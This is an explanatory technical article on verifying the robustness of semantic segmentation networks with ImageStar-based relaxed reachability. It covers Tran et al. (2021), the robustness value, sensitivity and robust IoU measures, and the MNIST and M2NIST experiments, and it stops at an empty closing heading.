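# Robustness verification of semantic segmentation neural networks with relaxed reachability (Tran et al., 2021)

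## What it means for a segmentation network to be robust

Semantic segmentation is the task of giving every pixel of an image a class label, such as road, pedestrian or background. A semantic segmentation network is a neural network that computes one score per class for each pixel and gives the pixel the label with the highest score. The output, usually called a mask, is an image that holds a label at each position instead of a colour. Developers use such networks in self-driving vehicles, computer-aided diagnosis and the inspection of manufactured parts. For a 128 by 128 image with 11 classes, the network computes 180,224 scores, according to VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation*, a tutorial from the Vanderbilt University lab behind the 2021 method. A classifier that gives the whole image one of the same 11 labels computes only 11 scores.

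Like classifiers, segmentation networks can fail on images that look unchanged to a person. Arnab (2018) tested leading networks on imperceptibly perturbed images and found that the damage varied widely. Deeplab v2 held up significantly better than networks with higher accuracy on public benchmarks, so accuracy is not a reliable guide to robustness. In an example from *Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023), changing each pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range pushed a standard model's output for a photograph towards "grass" or "sky", whichever the attacker had picked. The problem persists, and *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) presents an attack that beats earlier ones on two mainstream models, DeepLabV3 and PSPNet.

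A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust, because the attack may have missed a damaging input. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) runs three different attacks on photographs of pets and keeps the most damaging result for each image, but treats the outcome only as an upper bound on the network's worst-case performance, one that may be too optimistic. For changes confined to one part of the image, *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs* (2025) concludes that a single localized attack does not characterize the worst case, and proposes combining several attacks across regions. Testing every possible change is also infeasible. If each pixel of a 28 by 28 image may either keep its value or move by one grey level, there are 2 to the power 784 possible images, or about 10 to the power 236.

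A verifier handles all of these images together. It takes the perturbation set, which contains every image obtainable from one original image by a stated, bounded change, and computes a set of outputs. The review *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* calls this reachability analysis, and notes that some methods compute the set of outputs exactly while others compute a larger set that provably contains every true output. With either kind of method, if a pixel has the same label everywhere in the computed set, this proves that it has that label for every image in the perturbation set. The proof covers only that original image and that kind of change.

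### The 2021 chapter

Assion (2019) wrote in *The Attack Generator* that robustness evaluation should ideally rest on provable methods, but that these did not yet scale to tasks as complex as segmentation, so testers had to rely on attacks. Tran et al. (2021) addressed the problem of proving that segmentation networks are robust, which by their account no one had yet considered, in *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*. They presented the work in July 2021 at CAV, the main conference on computer-aided verification.

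The group had already described a method for classifiers in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020). An ImageStar is a compact representation of a set of images. According to Johnson's slides, a classifier of handwritten digits is robust for an image if the lowest score the true class can reach over the whole set is above the highest score any other class can reach.

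For segmentation, the question of robustness arises at every pixel, and the networks contain layers that classifiers mostly lack, such as up-sampling layers, which enlarge the shrunken internal image back to full size. Tran and colleagues worked out how to pass sets of images through transposed and dilated convolutions, proposed several measures of robustness for a whole mask, and added a setting that trades precision for speed. They built this into the lab's verification tool, NNV, which *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) had introduced the year before.

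Segmentation needed new robustness measures because the yes-or-no answer used for classifiers does not suit it well. Pal, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, explains in the dissertation *Reachability-Based Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) that an object in a picture is identified by a cluster of pixels with the same label rather than by a single pixel. A network that mislabels two pixels at the edge of a road has arguably not failed, but a strict yes-or-no rule would treat it the same as one that mislabels the whole road.

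### The perturbation set

The model of the attack is the original image plus a weighted sum of "noise images". In the notation of Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, slightly simplified, a perturbed image x′ is

x′ = x + λ₁n₁ + λ₂n₂ + … + λᵣnᵣ

where x is the original, each nᵢ is a fixed noise image, and each coefficient λᵢ may take any value between a lower and an upper bound. The verifier knows the bounds but not the values. Pal, Lee and Johnson, in *Benchmark* (2023), a set of test problems for verification tools, use the same construction. They take it from the 2021 chapter and call it an unknown-bounded adversarial attack.

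Their standard example darkens bright pixels. It uses one noise image, with the value −1 wherever the original pixel is brighter than a threshold d and 0 everywhere else. They set d to 150 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The coefficient ε runs from 1 − Δε to 1, so a larger Δε gives a larger set of images. At ε = 1, every bright pixel is one grey level darker. With Δε = 1, a pixel of value 200 can take any value from 199 to 200. With Δε = 0.1, it can only take values from 199 to 199.1, so the set no longer includes the original image.

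The number of coefficients matters as much as their range. With one coefficient, all the bright pixels darken in step, so the set is a line segment of images. If every attacked pixel has its own coefficient, the pixels vary independently and the set has one dimension per attacked pixel. The sets in the darkening example are small. If pixels can only hold whole numbers, the one-coefficient set with Δε = 1 contains exactly two images, the original and the darkened one, and both can be tested directly. The proof also covers the fractional values in between, but its main advantage over testing comes with larger or more independent changes.

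### Robust, non-robust and unknown pixels

Hashemi and colleagues classify each pixel by its label across the whole perturbation set. A pixel is robust if its label matches the original output for every allowed choice of coefficients, non-robust if its label differs from the original for every such choice, and unknown if some choices change the label and others do not.

Pal and colleagues use the same three words, but they call a pixel unknown when the verifier cannot guarantee its robustness, so the pixel may or may not be robust. Their definition describes what the verifier can prove, whereas the 2025 definition describes the network itself, regardless of what anyone has computed. In the abstract of the 2021 chapter, Tran and colleagues are closer to Pal and colleagues' usage, since they refer to the percentage of pixels that "can be proven robust".

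If the verifier failed to decide, a slower and more precise computation may still prove the pixel robust. But if some perturbations do change the label, more computation can't prove the pixel robust, and an attacker who controls the coefficients can change the label at will, so for safety purposes the pixel has failed. Some tools for classifiers report the two cases separately. In an example from MathWorks, the verifier sorts 500 inputs into 493 "verified", 2 "violated" and 5 "unproven".

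The 2025 definition also leaves the non-robust category empty whenever the perturbation set contains the original image, as it does if all the coefficients may be zero. The original image gives the original label, so no pixel can change its label under every allowed choice of coefficients. Every vulnerable pixel is then classed as unknown. A report of zero non-robust pixels may therefore show only that the set included the original image.

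To assign a status, Hashemi and colleagues compute an interval of possible scores for each class at each pixel. They take the class whose interval has the highest lower end and check whether that lower end is above the upper ends of all the other intervals. If it is, the pixel is robust when that class matches the original label and non-robust when it does not. Otherwise, the pixel is unknown. But intervals can overlap even when the label never changes. Suppose the score for "road" ranges from 2 to 4 and the score for "building" is always one point lower, so it ranges from 1 to 3. Road always scores higher, but the intervals overlap between 2 and 3, so the pixel is marked unknown. A count of unknown pixels therefore mixes pixels whose label can change with pixels that are robust but that the method is too loose to verify.

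A smaller mismatch concerns the word "robust". Pal and colleagues describe robust pixels as those that keep their correct classification, whereas the 2025 definition requires only that the label not change. A pixel that the network mislabels in the same way on the clean image and under attack is therefore robust only under the 2025 definition.

### Three measures for a whole image

The robustness value (RV) is the percentage of pixels that are robust:

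RV = (number of robust pixels / number of pixels) × 100%

If the verifier is sound, meaning that it never counts a non-robust pixel as robust, the RV it reports is a lower limit on the true percentage of robust pixels. Attacks give an upper limit by finding pixels that definitely change. RV is strict because it counts a pixel as non-robust if any image in the set can change that pixel's class. Different images may change different pixels, so the share of non-robust pixels can be larger than the share that any single image changes.

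Robustness sensitivity (RS) relates the damage to the size of the attack:

RS = (non-robust pixels + unknown pixels) / attacked input pixels

Robust IoU adapts the usual accuracy measure for segmentation. For one label, intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels that have the label in both the reference mask and the predicted mask, divided by the number that have it in at least one of them. Robust IoU uses the verified output as the predicted mask and averages over the L labels:

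Robust IoU = (IoU₁ + IoU₂ + … + IoU_L) / L

Pal and colleagues work through all three on a 4 by 4 image. Three dark pixels, with values 2, 0 and 1, form a digit "1" at the top of the third column. The other thirteen pixels are background, with values between 250 and 255. Two of the background pixels have the value 254, and the attack can independently change each of them to any value from 253 to 254, while all other pixels stay fixed. Pal and colleagues then assume that the network mislabels two background pixels as "7".

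Fourteen of the sixteen pixels keep their label, so RV is 14/16, or 0.875 as a fraction. Two output pixels fail and the attack touches two input pixels, so RS is 2/2 = 1. Robust IoU takes a little more work:

| Label | Pixels in reference | Pixels in verified output | Intersection | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 13 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 0.8462 |
| "1" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| "7" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

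The mean of the last column is 0.6154, most of the drop coming from the bottom row. There is no "7" in the picture, but because the label turns up in the output it counts as a third class with an IoU of zero. Averaged over the two labels that are really there, the result would be 0.9231. This is more than a quibble, because Pal and colleagues also set limits for what counts as safe: an RV of at least 0.9 and a robust IoU of at least 0.8. The example misses both, but with the two-label average it would pass the second. (For RS their text has a limit of 100 and the specification beside it has 0.8, so the example passes one and fails the other.)

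The attack in this example can leave the image unchanged, so the 2025 definition would class the two mislabelled pixels as unknown rather than non-robust. RS would be the same because it adds the two categories together.

RV can be badly misleading on larger images. Suppose a 64 by 84 pixel image (5,376 pixels) contains one 50-pixel object on a plain background, and an attack makes the network label the whole object as background. RV is still 99.1%, but robust IoU is only about 0.5, the mean of 0.991 for the background and 0 for the object. If the object were a pedestrian, robust IoU would be the more useful measure.

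RS does not help much with this. It counts the non-robust and unknown pixels, which are all the pixels that RV leaves out, so for a given image and attack it follows directly from RV and the number of attacked pixels. RS also falls as the attack spreads, since the same 50 non-robust or unknown pixels give an RS of 10 if the attack changes five input pixels and about 0.009 if it changes all 5,376. Comparing RS between attacks of different sizes is therefore risky. Counting unknown pixels as failures is a sensible precaution when deciding whether to deploy the network, but it means that RS, like RV, partly depends on the verifier. A less precise verifier will give a higher RS for the same network and attack.

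The definition of robust IoU is also incomplete. The formula needs one label per pixel, but an unknown pixel may have several possible labels, so the result depends on a convention for choosing among them. The result also depends on the reference mask. Pal and colleagues compare the verified output with the ground truth in their definition, but when they describe the property a verifier should check, they compare it with the network's output on the original image. If the ground truth is the reference, a network that mislabels many pixels in the original image will have a low robust IoU even if no perturbation changes any label.

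## How relaxed reachability proves labels pixel by pixel

The verifier passes the perturbation set through the network one layer at a time, using each layer's output set as the next layer's input. Since the perturbation set usually contains infinitely many images, the method needs a compact way to represent such sets and a rule for passing them through each type of layer.

### The ImageStar

In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, an ImageStar is a triple ⟨c, V, P⟩. Here c is the centre image, V is a list of generator images v₁, …, vₘ of the same size, and P is a condition on the coefficients α₁, …, αₘ. The set consists of every image

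x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ, where Cα ≤ d

C is a matrix and d is a vector, so each row of Cα ≤ d is one linear inequality, such as α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0. A star set is built the same way, but with vectors instead of images. According to VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, star sets can represent any bounded convex polytope (a flat-sided region without dents) in any number of dimensions.

The attack model with noise images has this form. The original image is the centre, the noise images are the generators, and the bounds on the coefficients are the inequalities. If one pixel of a 4 by 4 grey image may change by up to 2 in either direction, the set needs only one generator, with a 1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else. Its coefficient α satisfies −2 ≤ α ≤ 2. An attack that changes every pixel of a 64 by 84 image independently needs 5,376 generators. Each is a full image, so the set contains about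 29 million numbers before it reaches the first layer.

### Layers that map a set exactly

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels by the weights, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. Apart from the bias the operation is linear, so filtering a weighted sum of images gives the same weighted sum of the filtered images. Writing W∗x for the filtering step and b for the bias,

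Conv(c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ) = (W∗c + b) + α₁(W∗v₁) + … + αₘ(W∗vₘ)

The result is another ImageStar. Its centre is the old centre with the filters applied and the bias added, its generators are the old generators with only the filters applied, and its inequalities are unchanged. The new set contains exactly the images the layer can produce from the old set.

When a convolution is applied to an ImageStar, the bias must be added only to the centre. Take a filter with 1 and 1 in its top row, −1 and 0 in its bottom row, and a bias of −1. Apply it to a patch with 0 and 4 + α in the top row and 2 and 3 in the bottom row, where α runs from −2 to 2. The output is 0 + (4 + α) − 2 − 1 = 1 + α, which ranges from −1 to 3. The centre contributes 1 and the generator contributes 1 times α. If the bias were also added to the generator, the generator's coefficient would fall from 1 to 0, and the computed output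 would be 1 whatever value of α the attacker chose. The verifier would then miss every other possible output and could "prove" false properties. The formula in VeriVITAL's *ImageStar & VolumeStar* applies the same Conv to the centre and the generators and omits this distinction.

The same argument covers the other layers in segmentation networks. A dilated convolution spreads the filter's weights apart to cover a wider area, so each sum uses different pixels but is still linear. A transposed convolution, which enlarges the image, multiplies each input pixel by the whole filter and adds up the overlapping copies in a larger output. Average pooling replaces each small window with its mean. Batch normalization, which rescales each channel using statistics from training, multiplies the centre and generators by the same factor and shifts only the centre. These layers are all affine, meaning linear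 plus a constant, so they map an ImageStar exactly.

For m generators, an affine layer takes about as much computation as running the layer on m + 1 ordinary images. Keeping the generators as images lets the verifier apply a convolution filter directly, and a 3 by 3 filter has only nine weights. If the verifier flattened a 64 by 84 image into a vector, a convolution with an output of the same size would become a matrix with nearly 29 million entries, most of them zero.

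### Splitting at max pooling and ReLU

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window, and which pixel is largest may depend on the coefficients. Suppose a window contains 4 + α, 3 and two smaller constants, with α again between −2 and 2. The maximum is 4 + α when α ≥ −1 and 3 when α ≤ −1. An exact analysis splits the ImageStar in two and adds one of these inequalities on α to each part. To avoid the split, the verifier can introduce a new coefficient β for the maximum, with β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6. This keeps a single set but includes false values. At α = −2, the true maximum is 3, but β may be anything from 3 to 6.

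ReLU, the function max(0, x), can raise the same problem at any neuron, meaning any value in an internal image. When the input x has the same sign over the whole set, the function is affine, since the output is x if x is positive and 0 if x is negative. The problem arises at crossing neurons, whose input ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u. For example, if x = α − 1 with α between −2 and 2, x ranges from −3 to 1, and an exact analysis splits the set at α = 1.

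Each crossing neuron can double the number of sets, so n crossing neurons can produce 2ⁿ sets. Twenty can produce over a million, and an internal image has thousands of neurons. The actual number can be smaller, because many combinations of inequalities contradict each other and the verifier can discard the resulting empty sets. It can also process the remaining sets in parallel. But the number of sets is still hard to predict. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* reports a test of the classifier VGG19 on one photograph of a bell pepper. The exact analysis took 73 seconds for one very small perturbation set and 1,770 seconds for another that was twice as wide and at a different point on the path towards an attack image.

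### The triangle

The alternative is to replace the bent graph of the ReLU by a region with straight sides. For a crossing neuron with input x between l and u, the verifier introduces a new coefficient y for the output and adds three inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The three bounds enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its base is |l| and its height is u, so its area is |l|u/2. The ReLU's graph runs along the two lower sides, and the rest of the triangle contains points that the ReLU cannot produce. For the range −3 to 1, the upper line is y = 0.25x + 0.75 and the area is 1.5.

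With this rule, a ReLU layer always turns one ImageStar into one ImageStar. Each crossing neuron adds one coefficient and three inequalities, so the size of the representation grows in proportion to the number of crossing neurons instead of exponentially.

Many other verifiers use a looser region. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual form, which has the same upper line but only one lower line, y ≥ sx, with a slope s between 0 and 1. It calls the area between these lines and the true function the relaxation error. With s = 0 and the range −3 to 1, the area is 2, compared with 1.5 for the tighter region. DeepPoly, a verifier that uses a single lower line, runs faster on small networks but loses precision as networks grow. On a medium-sized digit classifier, under the widest attack in the ImageStar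 experiments, it proved 38 of 100 images robust, while the ImageStar method proved 88.

Even the full triangle loses precision because it treats each neuron separately. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, discusses LP-FULL, the tightest verifier that relaxes neurons one at a time. The largest perturbation LP-FULL can certify is usually 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the largest that complete methods can certify. Some robust pixels will therefore remain unproved no matter how long the verifier runs.

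### Quick estimates and linear programs

The size of the triangle depends on l and u, which the verifier must compute. The precise method solves two linear programs (LPs) per neuron to find the smallest and largest values of x over all coefficients that satisfy Cα ≤ d. The faster method uses only the separate range of each coefficient, setting each one to the end of its range that makes x smallest, then to the end that makes x largest. This takes a few additions and multiplications, but it ignores any inequality that links two coefficients.

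Suppose a neuron has input x = a + b + 0.5, where the coefficients a and b are each between −1 and 1 and a + b ≤ 0.

| | Range of x | Area of the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Quick estimate | −1.5 to 2.5 | 1.875 |
| Linear programs | −1.5 to 0.5 | 0.375 |

The quick estimate sets both coefficients to 1 and gets an upper bound of 2.5, but those values violate the condition a + b ≤ 0. Solving the LP lowers the bound on x to 0.5, which shrinks the triangle to a fifth of its area. The practical gain is somewhat smaller, because the ImageStar keeps the condition even when the quick estimate is used, and this cuts off the part of the loose triangle beyond x = 0.5. The remaining region has an area of 1.125, three times that of the tight triangle, and allows the neuron's output to reach 1.25, although the true maximum is 0.5.

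Conditions that link coefficients usually come from the network, not the attack. If the attacker can set each coefficient independently within its bounds, the quick estimate is exact until the set reaches the first ReLU or max pooling layer. Every triangle then links a new coefficient to the old ones, so the estimates tend to get worse with depth. Loose bounds also add error in later layers, because a neuron whose true input is always positive may appear to cross zero and get a triangle it does not need.

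Solving an LP for every neuron is slow. In an example from the 2020 ImageStar paper, an internal image of 224 by 224 by 32 values would take about 10 hours at a hundredth of a second per LP. That paper's method therefore runs the quick estimate first. The estimated range is never too narrow, so only neurons whose estimated range crosses zero need an LP. Even so, ReLU and max pooling layers took up most of the reachability time on VGG19 because of the LPs, and the paper lists reducing the number of LPs as the next task.

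### The relaxation factor

Relaxed reachability reduces the number of LPs the verifier solves. Tran and colleagues let the user choose what share of the LPs to solve, and for the remaining crossing neurons the verifier builds the triangle from the quick estimate. In NNV, the user sets a relaxation factor from 0 to 1. According to VeriVITAL's *reachOptions Reference*, the tool solves all the LPs at 0, which is the default and the most precise setting, and none at 1, which is the fastest. With 200 crossing neurons in a layer and a factor of 0.9, the tool would solve LPs for 20 of them and use estimates for the other 180. VeriVITAL's tutorial on segmenting images with several digits uses a factor of 0.5.

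The loss of precision can be small. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) tests factors of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 on networks that classify graphs. On a power-grid benchmark, all three verified as many cases as the full set of LPs and ran 2 to 9 times faster. On a benchmark of protein graphs, a factor of 0.5 verified as many cases as the full set for perturbations of up to 0.01, in half the time. It is uncertain how far these results carry over to segmentation, because the precision lost to a loose bound depends on how many layers follow it and how close the scores are.

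When the relaxation factor is strictly between 0 and 1, the verifier also has to choose which neurons get LP. VeriVITAL's *Adding New Reachability Methods* specifies the fraction of neurons but not how to choose them. The verifier could pick them at random or rank them by their estimated bounds, using the width of the range (u − l), the bound furthest from zero, or the area of the triangle. These rankings can disagree. A neuron with the range −10 to 0.1 has a width of 10.1 but an area of only 0.5, because its output is almost always close to 0. A neuron with the range −2 to 2 has a width of 4 and an area of 2. Ranking by width or by the furthest bound puts the first neuron ahead, even though there is little to gain from using LP on it.

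Area is the relaxation error itself, so it seems the best of these measures, but it doesn't measure how much an LP would tighten the triangle. If no linking condition affects a neuron, the LP returns the same bounds as the estimate and the time is wasted, however large the triangle. This is true of every neuron in the first ReLU layer when the coefficients are bounded independently. Area also doesn't measure how an error affects the final labels. A small error may decide the label of a pixel with two nearly equal scores, while a large one elsewhere may change nothing.

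### From scores to labels

After the last convolution, the ImageStar describes all the scores together, one channel per class. Many networks then apply softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. It never changes which class comes out on top, so the verifier can skip it. Pal and colleagues describe the remaining step, which follows the 2021 chapter. For the pixel in row i and column j, the verifier collects every class that could have the highest score somewhere in the set:

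pc(i, j) = {l₁, …, lₘ}

This search works like the one for max-pooling, but it compares the channels at one pixel instead of the pixels in one window. The pixel is robust if pc(i, j) contains only the original label, non-robust if it doesn't contain that label, and unknown if it contains that label and others. In *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues use sets that contain the true output only with a stated probability.

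An ImageStar allows a more precise test than comparing separate score intervals, because all the scores depend on the same coefficients. Suppose "building" always scores one point below "road". The verifier can maximize the difference, building minus road, by solving a single LP. The maximum is −1, so the verifier rules out "building" as a label for that pixel. Testing every rival class this way takes a lot of computation, because a 64 by 84 mask with 11 classes has up to 53,760 such comparisons, although quick estimates can settle the easy ones.

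### Why relaxation cannot create a false proof

The procedure is safe because each looser approximation contains the tighter one. The quick estimate of a neuron's range contains the range from the LPs, which contains every value the neuron can take. A wider range also gives a higher upper line. ReLU is convex, meaning its graph bends upwards, so a chord across a longer interval lies on or above the chord across a shorter interval inside it. The loose triangle therefore contains the tight one, which contains the true graph.

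If the set entering a layer contains every true internal image, so does the set leaving it, because affine layers are exact and the rules for ReLU and max pooling only add points. This holds at every layer, so pc(i, j) contains every label the pixel can have. If "road" is the only label in the computed list, it is the only possible label. Skipping LPs can add labels to the list but never removes a possible one. If the original label is missing from the list, the pixel cannot have that label, so a non-robust result is also correct.

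Relaxation can leave a robust pixel unproven, as the example with a and b shows. Suppose that at one pixel "road" always scores 1 and "building" scores y, the output of that neuron. With the LP bounds, y is at most 0.5, so the pixel is robust. With the quick estimate, y might reach 1.25, so "building" is added to the list of possible labels and the pixel becomes unknown, although no allowed perturbation can change its label. With a factor of 0, the method always proves at least as many pixels as with any other factor. Lowering the factor from one intermediate value to another does not guarantee this, because the LPs may be solved for different neurons.

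VeriVITAL's *Verification Methods* lists the over-approximate method as sound but not complete, and the exact method as both sound and complete. When the result is "unknown", the network may also have a real failure. In the bell pepper test, when the image was 98% of the way to an attack image, the over-approximate analysis of VGG19 returned "unknown", but the exact analysis found a perturbed image that the network labels as a strawberry.

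The lemmas assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and LP solvers accept solutions that violate the inequalities by a small tolerance. VeriVITAL's tutorial stores its images in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. If the score for "road" exceeds the score for "building" by less than the accumulated error, the verifier could declare a pixel robust when it is not. The deployed network also rounds, and can do so differently on different hardware. Requiring the winning score to lead by a small margin makes such mistakes less likely, but a strict guarantee would need a bound on the rounding error at every step.

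## What the experiments on digit images found

### Three datasets made from MNIST

Tran and colleagues evaluated relaxed reachability on small images of handwritten digits. The digits never overlap, so there is little doubt about which pixels belong to which digit. They prepared three datasets from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images with one digit each. MNIST has one label per image, so for the first dataset they added a mask that labels every pixel as background or as part of the digit.

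M2NIST places several MNIST digits on a canvas of 64 by 84 pixels. A network computes a score for each of eleven classes (the ten digits and the background) at every pixel, or 59,136 scores per image. Its creators meant the dataset for teaching the basics of segmentation without large networks that take a long time to train. It has only 5,000 images, which VeriVITAL considered too few for reasonable performance. The lab generated another 50,000 with a script, trained on those, and kept the original 5,000 for testing. The last dataset is a reduced M2NIST with images of 28 by 56 pixels and one or two digits. The lab generated 50,000 of these for training and 10,000 for testing.

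Pal and colleagues write instead that they split the original M2NIST into 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, but that dataset has only 5,000. Their numbers match the reduced version, so they may have confused the two. This makes the accuracy scores for M2NIST harder to trust, but it doesn't affect the robustness proofs, which hold for whatever images the verifier analysed.

### The networks

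Pal and colleagues took five networks from the 2021 chapter for their 2023 benchmark and trained three more. Two of the MNIST networks are from 2021, and the one with 16 layers is new. The three M2NIST networks with an IoU score in their names are probably also from 2021.

| Network | Layers | ReLU layers | Average pooling | Transposed convolution | Mean IoU | Weighted IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
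| mnist_21_iou83 | 21 | 3 | no | no | 0.8335 | 0.9427 |
| mnist_avg_21 | 21 | 3 | yes | yes | 0.8675 | 0.9490 |
| mnist_16 | 16 | 2 | no | no | 0.8376 | 0.9430 |
| m2nist_avg_iou62 | 16 | 3 | yes | no | 0.6210 | 0.9464 |
| m2nist_avg_iou75 | 22 | 8 | yes | yes | 0.7502 | 0.9660 |
| m2nist_iou72_24 | 24 | 5 | no | no | 0.7271 | 0.9635 |
| m2nist_avg_22 | 22 | 8 | yes | yes | 0.7495 | 0.9650 |
| m2nist_avg_24 | 24 | 4 | yes | yes | 0.8321 | 0.9466 |

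The layer counts come from the diagrams in the 2023 paper. The names m2nist_avg_iou62 and m2nist_avg_iou75 don't include a layer count, so which diagram belongs to each is inferred from the networks' scores.

Mean IoU gives every class the same weight, while weighted IoU weights each class by its number of pixels. Background fills most of an M2NIST image, so a network can reach a weighted IoU of 0.95 and still do badly on the digits, as m2nist_avg_iou62 does. According to VeriVITAL's notes, each file name includes the weighted IoU, but the numbers 83, 62, 75 and 72 clearly match the mean. The network in the last row of the table has by far the best mean IoU on M2NIST but nearly the worst weighted IoU. Either it labels digits better and background worse than the others, or one of the figures is wrong.

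### The design that did best

Tran and colleagues' main conclusion from the 2021 experiments is that developers should shrink the image with average pooling, enlarge it again with transposed convolution, and use as few ReLU layers as possible. Networks built this way were accurate, more robust to attacks and easier to verify. Other groups can rerun the experiments using the code in *verivital/nnv*, released by trhoangdung (Tran's user name), Johnson and colleagues (2021).

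The 2023 scores fit the claim about accuracy. On MNIST, the network with average pooling and transposed convolution has the highest mean IoU, with the same number of layers and ReLU layers as mnist_21_iou83. The 16-layer network has one ReLU layer fewer than mnist_21_iou83, and its mean IoU is no lower. On M2NIST, the best network has four ReLU layers, and the two with eight score about 0.08 lower. Average pooling without transposed convolution gives the worst result of all. But these networks differ in several ways at once. For example, the M2NIST network with four ReLU layers has batch normalization and the two with eight don't, which could explain the gain. Chance in training seems a less likely explanation, at least judging by m2nist_avg_iou75 and m2nist_avg_22, which appear to have the same layers and differ in mean IoU by less than 0.001.

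The recommended design helps the verifier because average pooling and transposed convolution are affine, so analyzing them loses no precision. Leaving out ReLU layers also reduces the number of triangle relaxations and linear programs the verifier needs.

The claim about robustness is harder to assess, because the robustness value (RV) depends on the verifier's precision as well as on the network. Suppose two networks both keep the label of 95% of pixels under every allowed perturbation, but the verifier can prove this for only 94% of pixels on the first network and 85% on the second. Those percentages are the reported RVs, so the first network looks more robust when it is only easier to analyse.

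Part of the gain from average pooling seems to be independent of the analysis tool, because averaging dampens small local changes. If one pixel in a 2 by 2 window changes by one grey level, the average changes by a quarter of a level. Max pooling passes on the full change whenever that pixel is the brightest in the window.

Removing ReLU layers makes a network easier to verify, but not necessarily more robust. If a network had no ReLU layers, the verifier could compute its reachable set exactly, but the network could still be very fragile. If it multiplied one input pixel by a large enough weight, changing that pixel by one grey level would flip a label.

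Attacks can separate the two effects. In the example, suppose attacks flip 12% of the second network's pixels. At most 88% of its pixels are then robust, compared with at least 94% for the first network, so the first is more robust. If attacks flip only 3% on each network, the results don't show which is more robust. Exact analysis could also separate the effects where the network and the perturbation set are small enough. RV alone cannot separate them, and neither can robustness sensitivity (RS) or robust IoU.

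This hardly matters to someone who needs a certificate, because a robust pixel is no use to them without a proof, and more pixels can be proved robust with the recommended design. It matters more to a developer who wants a network that withstands attacks but does not plan to verify it.

### When skipping linear programs saves time

Tran and colleagues also found that relaxed reachability considerably shortens verification of both classifiers and segmentation networks when the ReLU layers take up most of the analysis time. For example, skipping half of the linear programs cuts the total time by about 45% if they account for 90% of it, but by only 10% if they account for 20%. The saving can be smaller still, because looser bounds can add crossing neurons in later layers, and these neurons may need their own linear programs.

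So relaxation helps less with a network that follows the design advice and has few ReLU layers. It is most useful for a network with many ReLU layers that someone has already trained and does not want to replace.

### One to five darkened pixels

In a small robustness experiment in the 2023 benchmark, Pal and colleagues ran NNV's over-approximate method on the three MNIST networks, using 100 random digit images with at most one, two, three, four or five pixels darkened by one grey level. The paper gives accuracy scores for the five M2NIST networks but no robustness results.

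Average RV stayed above 99.98%. On average, at least 783.88 of the 784 pixels in an image were robust, none were non-robust, and at most 0.12 were unknown. Over all 100 images, that is about 12 unknown pixels out of 78,400. As more pixels were darkened, RV fell slightly and robust IoU fell to about 0.97.

A drop of 0.03 in robust IoU looks large next to a loss of 0.12 pixels per image. It probably comes from the penalty for stray labels, as with the "7" in the 4 by 4 example, rather than from damage to the shape of the digits. An MNIST image normally has two labels, so a single unresolved pixel that counts as a third would lower the image's score from 1 to about 0.67. If this happened in nine images out of a hundred, the average would fall to 0.97. Without the third label, losing one pixel from a digit of 100 pixels would lower that image's score by only 0.005, and the average would stay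 above 0.999.

The reference mask in this experiment was almost certainly the network's own output on the original image, rather than the ground truth. These networks have a mean IoU of 0.83 to 0.87 on clean images, so a robust IoU above 0.97 would hardly be possible if the verified output were compared with the ground truth.

Pal and colleagues read the downward trends as a sign that the networks are vulnerable to stronger attacks. The evidence for this is weak, because all of the decline comes from unknown pixels, which may be robust. Finding zero non-robust pixels is not reassuring either if the perturbation sets included the original image, as in the paper's worked example.

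RS stayed between about 0.01 and 0.03 and showed no steady trend. The paper attributes this to the complexity of the attacks, but RS divides the number of unresolved pixels by the number of attacked pixels, and the fact that both increased may be enough to explain it.

If pixels hold whole numbers, an attack this small can be checked by running the network on every possible image. Five pixels that may each drop by one level give 32 images per input, or 3,200 runs for 100 inputs, which takes very little computing. The runs would show whether any of these images changes the label of an unknown pixel.

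### How far the proofs reach

Each proof covers only one image and one attack, but the 100 images were a random sample, so the results give a statistical estimate for other MNIST digits. Even if all 100 had been fully robust, up to about 3% of other images could still contain a pixel that fails, at 95% confidence.

Proving that a network is robust also doesn't prove that its labels are correct. The three MNIST networks label about 97% of pixels correctly on clean images, which leaves 21 to 24 wrong pixels per image. Ordinary errors therefore affect nearly 200 times as many pixels as the attack put in doubt.

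Larger changes to an image need a new analysis. VeriVITAL's tutorial lets every pixel of an M2NIST image vary by up to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 grey levels in each direction, and describes this as a small perturbation to which segmentation is sensitive. Network size also matters. The tutorial lists an M2NIST network with 6.8 million parameters among the models too large for NNV's deterministic analysis, and gives a probabilistic result for it instead. The images are no larger than those in the 2021 experiments, so small images alone don't make deterministic analysis feasible.

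The results also don't carry over to natural scenes. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that digits are an easy case, with clear shapes and little clutter or occlusion. A street scene has partly hidden objects, changing light, and boundaries that even human annotators may draw differently. The digit experiments are better evidence about the verifier, such as which layers slow it down, than about how robust segmentation networks are in use.

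### The annual competition

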